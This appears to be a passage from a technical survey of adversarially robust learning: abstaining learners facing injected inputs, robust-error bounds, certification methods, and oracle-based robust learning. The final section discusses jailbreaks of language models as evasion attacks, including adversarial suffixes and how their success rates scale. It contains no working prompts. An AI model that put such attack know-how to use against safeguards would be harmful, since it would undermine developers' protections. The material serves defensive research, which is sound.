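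Setting $\beta=T$ gives order $d\log T$ mistakes and at most two expected clean abstentions, which confirms a conjecture of Goel and colleagues that the dependence on $d$ should be linear. For $d=10$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, the 2023 bounds are about 1,380 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. The new learner can trade one kind of error for the other:

| $\beta$ | Mistakes, at most | Expected clean abstentions, at most |
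|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 320 | 200 |
| $10^6$ | 480 | 2 |
| $10^8$ | 640 | 0.02 |

The limit on mistakes holds in every run, even if the adversary reacts to each answer and injects nearly all of the million inputs.

Suppose the learner must find a threshold and clean inputs are uniform. If the true threshold could lie anywhere in an interval of length $w$, the potential is $1+\beta w$. With $\beta$ equal to one million, the learner answers every input until $w$ falls below one millionth. Each mistake at least halves $w$, so an adversary who submits midpoints can cause about 20 mistakes. After that, the learner abstains on inputs near the middle of the remaining interval, and on all of the interval once $w$ is below a third of a millionth. A clean input lands in the interval less than once in a million rounds on average, so the learner rarely abstains on one. The cautious rule made no mistakes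 but abstained on up to 28 clean inputs.

This learner needs exact shattering probabilities, which is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating them directly would take $T^{O(d)}$ clean samples. With $d=10$ and $T=10^6$ rounds, $T^d$ is $10^{60}$.

### What the learner loses without the distribution

If $\mu$ is unknown, the learner has only the stream, which the adversary may have contaminated. Suppose the learner estimates $\rho_1$ by the share of past inputs whose labels the other examples do not determine. The adversary can push this share towards zero by injecting one input many times, even though the set of possible rules stays the same.

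The results depend on how much the adversary can react. An oblivious adversary decides before the first round which rounds to inject and with which inputs. An adaptive adversary can base each decision on the earlier clean inputs and the learner's answers. Earlier, Goel and colleagues gave algorithms with total error of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension, and it holds against oblivious adversaries.

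The method creates an expert for every possible small set of rounds. Each expert assumes that its rounds were clean and uses them to estimate the shattering probabilities. At least one expert is right, and a voting procedure does nearly as well as that expert. The number of experts is enormous, but it affects the guarantee only through its logarithm. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and $1/3$, the learner makes order $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and order $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ clean abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. With $\alpha=1/4$, both grow like $T^{3/4}$. For $d=10$ and this $\alpha$, ignoring constants, the abstention bound falls below the number of rounds only after about $10^{19}$ rounds.

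Edelman and Goel construct a class of VC dimension 1 and prove that every learner that doesn't know $\mu$ has a total error of at least order $\sqrt T$ on it, even against an oblivious adversary. The inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each rule in the class labels the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf 1 and all others 0.

For a million rounds, take a tree in which every node has 1,000 children, and divide the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the true path, and exactly one of these children is also on the path. The next block moves one level down. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and injects all the others. All blocks look alike, so the learner cannot tell which one counts:

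- If it answers 0 for every new child, it makes a mistake in each block where the child on the path appears, about 630 mistakes in total.
- If it abstains on every new child until it has seen the one on the path, it makes no mistakes but about 430 clean abstentions.

A learner that knew $\mu$ would recognize the clean block, abstain without penalty everywhere else and make at most one mistake. But this class was built to be hard. The rules for thresholds and intervals do not use $\mu$, and their errors grow only logarithmically.

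### The tight trade-off for oblivious adversaries

Blanchard and colleagues match this lower bound with a learner that does not try to estimate $\mu$. It uses a potential computed from the labeled history $S$:

$$\hat\Theta_\beta(S)=\sum_{U}\beta^{|U|}.$$

The sum covers every set $U$ of past examples for which every labeling is consistent with the rest of the history. The empty set contributes 1, and no set has more than $d$ examples. The learner again abstains if the potential would stay above three quarters of its current value under either label.

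In the tree, each child that has appeared exactly once, with label 0, adds $\beta$ to the potential until the child on the path appears. With $\beta=0.001$, the learner abstains on new children of a node until about 330 have appeared once each, then starts answering 0. If that answer is wrong, the true label determines the labels of all the other children, and the potential drops by at least a quarter.

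Each new example raises the potential by at most a factor of $1+\beta$, and each mistake lowers it by at least a quarter, so the learner makes at most about $3.5\,\beta T$ mistakes. To bound the abstentions, the proof counts the past inputs that would have made the learner abstain if they had arrived last. There are about $2d/\beta$ of these at most, because the sets $U$ have at most $d$ members. The clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the learner abstains on the $i$-th clean input with probability at most about $2d/(\beta i)$.

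Adding these probabilities gives order $(d/\beta)\log T$ clean abstentions. Giving older examples more weight in the potential removes the logarithm. For every $\alpha \in [0,1)$, the resulting learner makes order $T^\alpha$ mistakes and order $dT^{1-\alpha}$ expected clean abstentions. The best total error has order $\sqrt{dT}$. Blanchard and colleagues extend the tree construction to every $d$ to prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off for all classes by more than a constant factor.

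The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. For $d=10$ and a million rounds, the simpler potential with $\beta=0.005$ guarantees at most about 17,000 mistakes and 26,400 expected clean abstentions. The lower bound on their total, with its explicit constant, is about 3. Computation is also an obstacle, since a million past examples contain about $10^{53}$ sets of ten. Blanchard and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem.

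### Adversaries that react

When the learner knows $\mu$, the same bounds hold for oblivious and adaptive adversaries. When the learner does not know $\mu$, the proof for oblivious adversaries fails for adaptive ones. The proof reorders the clean inputs while keeping the injected ones fixed, but an adaptive adversary might have injected different inputs if the clean ones had arrived in a different order.

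The known remedy is to separate a set of clean inputs from the rest of the stream and show that it stays representative whatever the adversary does. This requires a limit on how many situations the adversary can steer the learner into. Fixing the labels of up to $\ell$ inputs leaves the subclass of rules that agree with them. A class has $\ell$-reduction dimension $D$ if, on any $n\ge D$ inputs, at most $n^D$ subclasses can arise this way. If there are few subclasses, a moderately large clean sample gives good estimates for all of them at once. Yu and Blanchard show that for linear classifiers with $p$ coordinates this dimension is at most of order $p^2\ell$.

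Blanchard and colleagues also start from experts that guess which rounds were clean, but combine them more efficiently. Every expert has a weight. The learner abstains when only a small share of the total weight backs either label, and it raises the weights of the experts that did answer. Otherwise it predicts the label with more weight behind it and halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. Each expert stores only a short list of shattered sets instead of its whole clean sample, which keeps the number of experts down.

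The resulting trade-off has the same powers of $T$ as in the oblivious case, with extra factors of $d$, $D$ and $\log T$. These are the best growth rates proved against adaptive adversaries when $\mu$ is unknown and the learner balances the two kinds of error:

| Class | Total error, up to logarithms and dimension factors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | $T^{1/2}$ | Goel and colleagues |
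| Axis-aligned rectangles | $T^{1/2}$ | Goel and colleagues |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | $T^{2/3}$, then $T^{1/2}$ | Edelman and Goel, then Blanchard and colleagues |
| Linear classifiers in any dimension | $T^{3/4}$, then $T^{1/2}$ | Yu and Blanchard, then Blanchard and colleagues |
| Any class of finite VC dimension | no bound that grows more slowly than $T$ | open |

The omitted factors are large. For linear classifiers, the mistake bound includes a term of order $p^5\log^5T$. With $p=2$ and $T=10^6$ rounds, this term is about 16 million before constants, more than the number of rounds.

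The result for linear classifiers is still notable because, as Edelman and Goel recount, a 2021 paper by Blum and colleagues proved that these classifiers are not robustly learnable, even in the plane, if an attacker can add correctly labeled training examples aimed at a particular test input. In the sequential model, an attacker can also inject many inputs to cause a mistake on one target, but that mistake counts only once. The learner can limit its total error by answering the injected inputs correctly or abstaining on them.

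It is still unknown whether any learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against adaptive adversaries without knowing $\mu$. Edelman and Goel also ask whether adaptive adversaries can force larger errors than oblivious ones on natural classes.

### Labels that stay hidden after an abstention

So far, the learner has received the true label even after abstaining, as it would if a human reviewer handled the case. In other applications, the label may stay hidden. If the learner knows $\mu$, the bounds stay the same, because the learner with the combined potential updates its set of possible rules only after a mistake.

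If $\mu$ is unknown, keeping only the examples with visible labels would bias the history, because the learner's decisions would determine which examples were kept. Blanchard and colleagues therefore keep every input without its label and use labels only after mistakes, to rule out classifiers. They also reset the set of possible classifiers at regular intervals, which limits how many sets the proof has to consider. Against oblivious adversaries, this gives the same trade-off up to constant factors, plus order $d\log^3T$ clean abstentions. For $d=10$, the added term exceeds $\sqrt{dT}$ until about a billion rounds, ignoring constants.

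The bounds against adaptive adversaries also hold with hidden labels. Each expert then also guesses which rounds it will get wrong and what the true labels will be. The team used AI models to improve parts of the proofs for adaptive adversaries and for hidden labels, and says it has checked them.

### Wrong labels

All these learners discard a rule as soon as it contradicts a label, so a single wrong label can eliminate the true rule. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and a clean input at 0.3 arrives with the wrong label 1. The cautious rule for thresholds then answers 1 for everything above 0.3, so an adversary can cause a mistake by submitting an input at 0.4. The true label of that input is 0, which contradicts the earlier label. No threshold fits both labels, so the cautious rule stops working.

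Goel and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem. In a thesis, Heinzler analyzes thresholds when each label is wrong with a fixed probability, and describes this as the first theoretical analysis of the problem. The learner still abstains where plausible thresholds disagree, but any label may be wrong, so the main difficulty is deciding when there is enough evidence to rule out a threshold. Heinzler also corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs for noise-free labels. Finally, Heinzler explores extending the shattering approach to noisy labels and identifies the obstacles, but gives error guarantees with noise only for thresholds.

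## What does a robust-error bound promise about a deployed model?

Unlike sequential learners, most classifiers in use do not change while an attacker probes them. A company trains one, tests it and installs it, and a robust-error bound applies to that fixed classifier.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Suppose a learner has enough data to bring the bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri down to 1% with 95% confidence. In words, the guarantee reads: with probability at least 95% over the training sample, the learner outputs a classifier for which at most 1% of fresh examples have an allowed perturbation that it gets wrong. Each part of the sentence contains an assumption:

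| Part of the guarantee | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "over the training sample" | The training examples are independent draws from one distribution | Many of the training photographs show the same scene |
| "the learner outputs" | The learner performs exact RERM | Adversarial training misses some perturbations |
| "fresh examples" | Nature draws the starting inputs from the training distribution | The attacker picks the photograph |
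| "allowed perturbation" | The attacker stays within $U$, which the learner knew in advance | The attacker rotates the image instead of changing pixel values |
| "gets wrong" | The original label stays correct throughout $U(x)$ | A few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 |

Within these limits, the guarantee covers an attacker who knows the classifier and always picks the worst perturbation. Trying many perturbations of the same input doesn't help the attacker, because the definition already counts the input as an error if any allowed perturbation causes a misclassification.

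The 95% refers to the training sample, not to individual inputs. One training sample in 20 may produce a classifier with a robust error above 1%, and a company cannot tell from the bound whether its own sample is one of these.

### Attackers outside the guarantee

If 1% of inputs are vulnerable, an attacker with a copy of the classifier can draw inputs from the same distribution, test them offline and find a vulnerable one after 100 attempts on average. The bound still holds even if the attacker then submits only that input. Learners allowed to abstain can limit this damage, but they need to see the test inputs or learn from feedback.

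Perturbations outside $U$ can be just as damaging. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that their network classifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under every $\ell_2$ perturbation of length up to 36/255. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255, the same network classified only 21.0% of the images correctly. The two results are compatible because that attack can move an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.7, about 12 times the certified radius.

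The guarantee also gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying new inputs. At a robust error of 1%, the chance that an attack succeeds on at least one of 500 independent inputs is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, and the expected number of successes is five. An attacker needs only 69 inputs for an even chance of at least one success.

To keep the chance of any failure among 500 inputs below 5%, the robust error would have to be about 0.01%. In the realizable setting, the sample size needed for robust error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so reaching 0.01% takes about 100 times as much data as reaching 1%.

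### Measuring robust error with attacks

For large networks, the theoretical bounds are usually too loose to be informative, so developers estimate robust error on examples they did not use to train or select the classifier. Checking exactly whether a classifier is robust on an example is NP-complete for common ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

Developers can instead run an attack on held-out examples. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so its success rate is only a lower bound on the robust error over those examples. The 2024 record of about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was estimated this way, so the true figure could be lower but not higher. Many defenses that looked strong in such tests failed against stronger attacks or attacks adapted to each defense.

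### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that the prediction does not change anywhere within some distance of a given input. The share of held-out examples without a certificate for the correct answer is an upper bound on the robust error over the held-out set, because some uncertified examples may still be robust. Certificates for $\ell_2$ perturbations mostly come from Lipschitz networks or randomized smoothing, which currently perform best according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

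Lipschitz networks have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the vector of class scores can change. If the scores move by a distance $t$, the highest can fall by $t/\sqrt2$ while the second highest rises by $t/\sqrt2$, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,t$. The prediction is therefore constant within a radius of

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

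With $L=1$ and a gap of 0.5, the radius is 0.35, or about 90/255. Computing it takes a single run of the network. Keeping $L$ small is difficult. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so 16 layers that can each double the size of a change give a bound of 65,536, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths exactly.

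Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer of $f$. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state the certified $\ell_2$ radius as

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the most frequent answer, which must exceed one half, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=90\%$, the radius is 0.64. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary, and moving the input 0.64 towards it lowers $p$ to exactly one half.

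Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample and allows a small probability $\alpha$ that the certificate is false. With $\alpha=0.1\%$ and 100,000 noisy copies that all receive the same answer, the certified radius at $\sigma=0.5$ is about 1.9, the largest this sample size allows. More noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Sun and colleagues let a second smoothed model choose the noise level for each input. The certificate remains valid as long as the chosen level is constant within the certified radius, and the failure probabilities of the two models add up. On CIFAR-10, at radii between 0.5 and 1, their method certified 15.6% to 20% more images, in relative terms, than earlier methods with input-dependent noise. It required about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

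Attacks and certificates together can closely bound the robust error on a test set. Lai and colleagues list a network trained with interval bound propagation, which computes a range for every value inside the network. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, the network has certificates for 35.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and an attack leaves 35.4% correctly classified, so its robust accuracy on these images must lie between the two figures. The tradeoff for this precision is an ordinary accuracy of only 48.9%.

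### From test images to new inputs

A certified rate describes the test images, and Hoeffding's inequality extends it to new inputs from the same distribution. For $n$ independent test inputs, the true rate falls more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

below the measured rate with probability at most $\delta$. For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. With randomized smoothing, one also has to subtract $\alpha$.

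Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters and reported higher certified rates than earlier Lipschitz networks. The next table also includes the best $\ell_\infty$ results in the comparison by Lai and colleagues, which come from other training methods:

| Dataset | Attack limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
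| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% | Lai and colleagues |
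| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% | Lai and colleagues |

Hu and colleagues obtained their CIFAR-10 figures from a network trained with additional generated images. At radius 72/255, the measured rate of 68.6% implies with 95% confidence that the network classifies at least 67.4% of new images correctly under every allowed perturbation, so its robust error is at most 32.6%. This bound requires no assumption about the training algorithm or the VC dimension.

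The certified radii are small. An $\ell_2$ change of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 color image, alters each color value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ certificate of 108/255 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes up to about 1.9/255, less than a quarter of the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

The margin of 1.2 points applies to a single classifier that the developer chose before looking at the test set. If the developer tests 100 versions and reports the best, the margin grows to 1.9 points. This kind of selection is harder to correct for on a public test set like that of CIFAR-10, because researchers have been choosing methods by their results on it for years.

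Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when failures are very rare. If all 10,000 test inputs have a correct certificate, the elimination argument bounds the robust error at 0.03% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to the 0.01% needed for 500 safe inputs would take about 29,000 test inputs without a failure.

Proofs of robustness certificates usually assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates issued by a program that had been formally proved correct for real arithmetic. An adversary who controls the weights can make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray addresses this by bounding the rounding error separately over the whole perturbation set.

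A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. During testing, the developer knows the labels and can check both. In use, the system can still compute a certified radius for each input. If that radius is at least $r$, an attacker who moved the input by at most $r$ did not change the answer. But if the classifier was wrong about the original input, it gives the same wrong answer to the altered one.

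### Unknown perturbation sets

A developer may want protection against every change that people would not notice, but nobody can write down that set of changes. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners that can access the perturbation set $U$ only through an attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labeled example, a perfect oracle either confirms that the classifier is robust on that example or returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong.

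Their simplest learner queries the oracle on each training example. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, the learner passes it with its correct label to an online learning algorithm, which updates the classifier. The learner stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no perturbations. In the realizable setting, the number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class, since each update follows a mistake. The required sample size has the same order as the PAC bound with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension.

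Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect oracle for every possible $U$ exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on a line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they are not learnable this way for some $U$. Suppose an input at 0 has label 0 and an input at 1 has label 1. The adversary can move the left input up to an unknown point $s$ and the right input down to just above $s$, so only a threshold at $s$ is robust. Each perturbation the oracle returns may reveal only whether $s$ lies to the left or right of the current threshold. With 1,024 possible positions for $s$, the learner needs about ten calls, but on a continuous line no finite number of calls is enough.

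The oracle approach has the practical advantage of extending easily to several kinds of attack. A learner can combine an oracle for small pixel changes and one for rotations into a single oracle for both by calling each in turn.

Real attack programs can miss harmful perturbations. Montasser and colleagues give a learner for such programs that keeps updating until one classifier has survived enough attacks in a row. If the Littlestone dimension is 10, the learner uses at most 11 classifiers, and 537 consecutive survivals are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The learner therefore needs at most 5,907 attacks. But the guarantee covers only attacks by the same program, which must not learn or change over time. A stronger program could succeed far more often.

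A developer who can monitor the deployed system gets a more general guarantee. Suppose the learner sees each successful perturbation with its true label and updates the classifier immediately. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the learner can limit the total number of successful attacks to the Littlestone dimension of the class, whatever $U$ is and however the attacker adapts. On a million independent inputs, a fixed classifier with 1% robust error can fail 10,000 times, while such a learner fails at most ten times if the Littlestone dimension is 10.

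### Random perturbations

Many disturbances have no attacker behind them, such as sensor noise. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier answers correctly when the perturbation is random:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\,[\,h(x+\delta)=y\,],$$

where $\delta$ follows a chosen distribution, for example the uniform distribution within the attack radius. Worst-case robustness requires the answer to be correct for every $\delta$.

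The two measures can differ greatly in high dimension. In the Gaussian model with 10,000 coordinates, the worst attack of radius 0.25 lowers the one-example classifier's average score of 10,000 by about 12,100. If each coordinate instead moves by 0.25 in a random direction, the changes largely cancel. The score then typically shifts by about 150, and nearly every input keeps its predicted label.

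Zhang and colleagues, who built the PRBench benchmark, argue that the probabilistic measure is often more practical, because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. In their comparison, adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness, often more than methods designed for random perturbations, but those methods kept higher accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

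Probabilistic robustness does not protect against an attacker. If one random perturbation in 1,000 fools the classifier at some input, an attacker who tries 500 of them succeeds with probability 39%, and one who searches with gradients may need far fewer tries. Randomized smoothing turns probabilistic robustness into worst-case robustness by taking a vote over the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. If the base classifier is right on most of these copies, the vote stays correct under every perturbation within the certified radius.

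### Perturbation sets for prompts

For language models, evasion attacks take the form of jailbreaks, prompts that make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Applying the theory requires a perturbation map for text, and every candidate has problems:

- $U(x)$ could contain all texts that differ from the prompt in a few characters. This covers typing errors but not a request in different words.
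- $U(x)$ could contain the prompt followed by up to 20 arbitrary tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ such suffixes, too many to check. Some also change the right response, such as a suffix that asks the model to explain why the request is dangerous.
- $U(x)$ could contain every text with the same meaning. This is closest to what developers want, but nobody can list the set, and people disagree about its limits.

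The 2026 sample bounds hold for any perturbation map, so the number of suffixes is not a statistical obstacle. The bigger problem is that the bounds assume the starting input $x$ comes from a fixed distribution, which fails when a user who wants to misuse a model writes the whole prompt. A robust error of 1% on a set of test requests would describe only requests from the same source, and an attacker can keep writing requests unlike them.

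Certificates are also hard to obtain. Brau and colleagues explain that the attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant. These layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their sensitivity grows with the size of the input, as the slope of $x^2$ grows with $x$. Designers can replace the product with a function of the distance between tokens, but the bound then gets worse as the text gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

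Randomized smoothing does not have this limitation. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects network intrusions. In one test, the detector withstood a fixed attack on 91.4% of the inputs it had originally classified correctly, while its certified accuracy over all inputs was 67.5%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The certificates cover only perturbations of bounded $\ell_2$ length, a measure that has no obvious meaning for a typed request.

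Theoretical work on adversarial training for language models relies on strong simplifications. In 2025, Shaopeng Fu and colleagues analyzed suffix attacks on linear transformers, whose attention layers lack the usual nonlinear step. The model performs linear regression from examples in the prompt, and the attacker appends more examples, whose inputs can be shifted by a limited amount. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ perturbed examples and the attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the bound on the error under attack depends on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. This ratio is the same when training uses 10 perturbed examples and the attack uses 100 as when training uses 20 and the attack uses 400.

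The result suggests that training on short adversarial suffixes can protect a model against much longer ones. In experiments with open-source language models, the jailbreak success rate rose with the same ratio, computed from suffix lengths. The experiments support the predicted scaling but do not bound any model's failure rate, because the attacks could miss suffixes that would have worked. The theorem concerns numerical errors in regression, not harmful text, and it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

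The results of Montasser and colleagues suggest a more modest guarantee. Their bound on the number of successful attacks is useless for large models, since a class of networks with a billion 16-bit parameters could have a Littlestone dimension of up to 16 billion. But a developer can hold one attack program fixed and run it on 10,000 held-out requests. If it succeeds on 2% of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that it succeeds on at most 3.2% of new requests from the same source. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new attack program.
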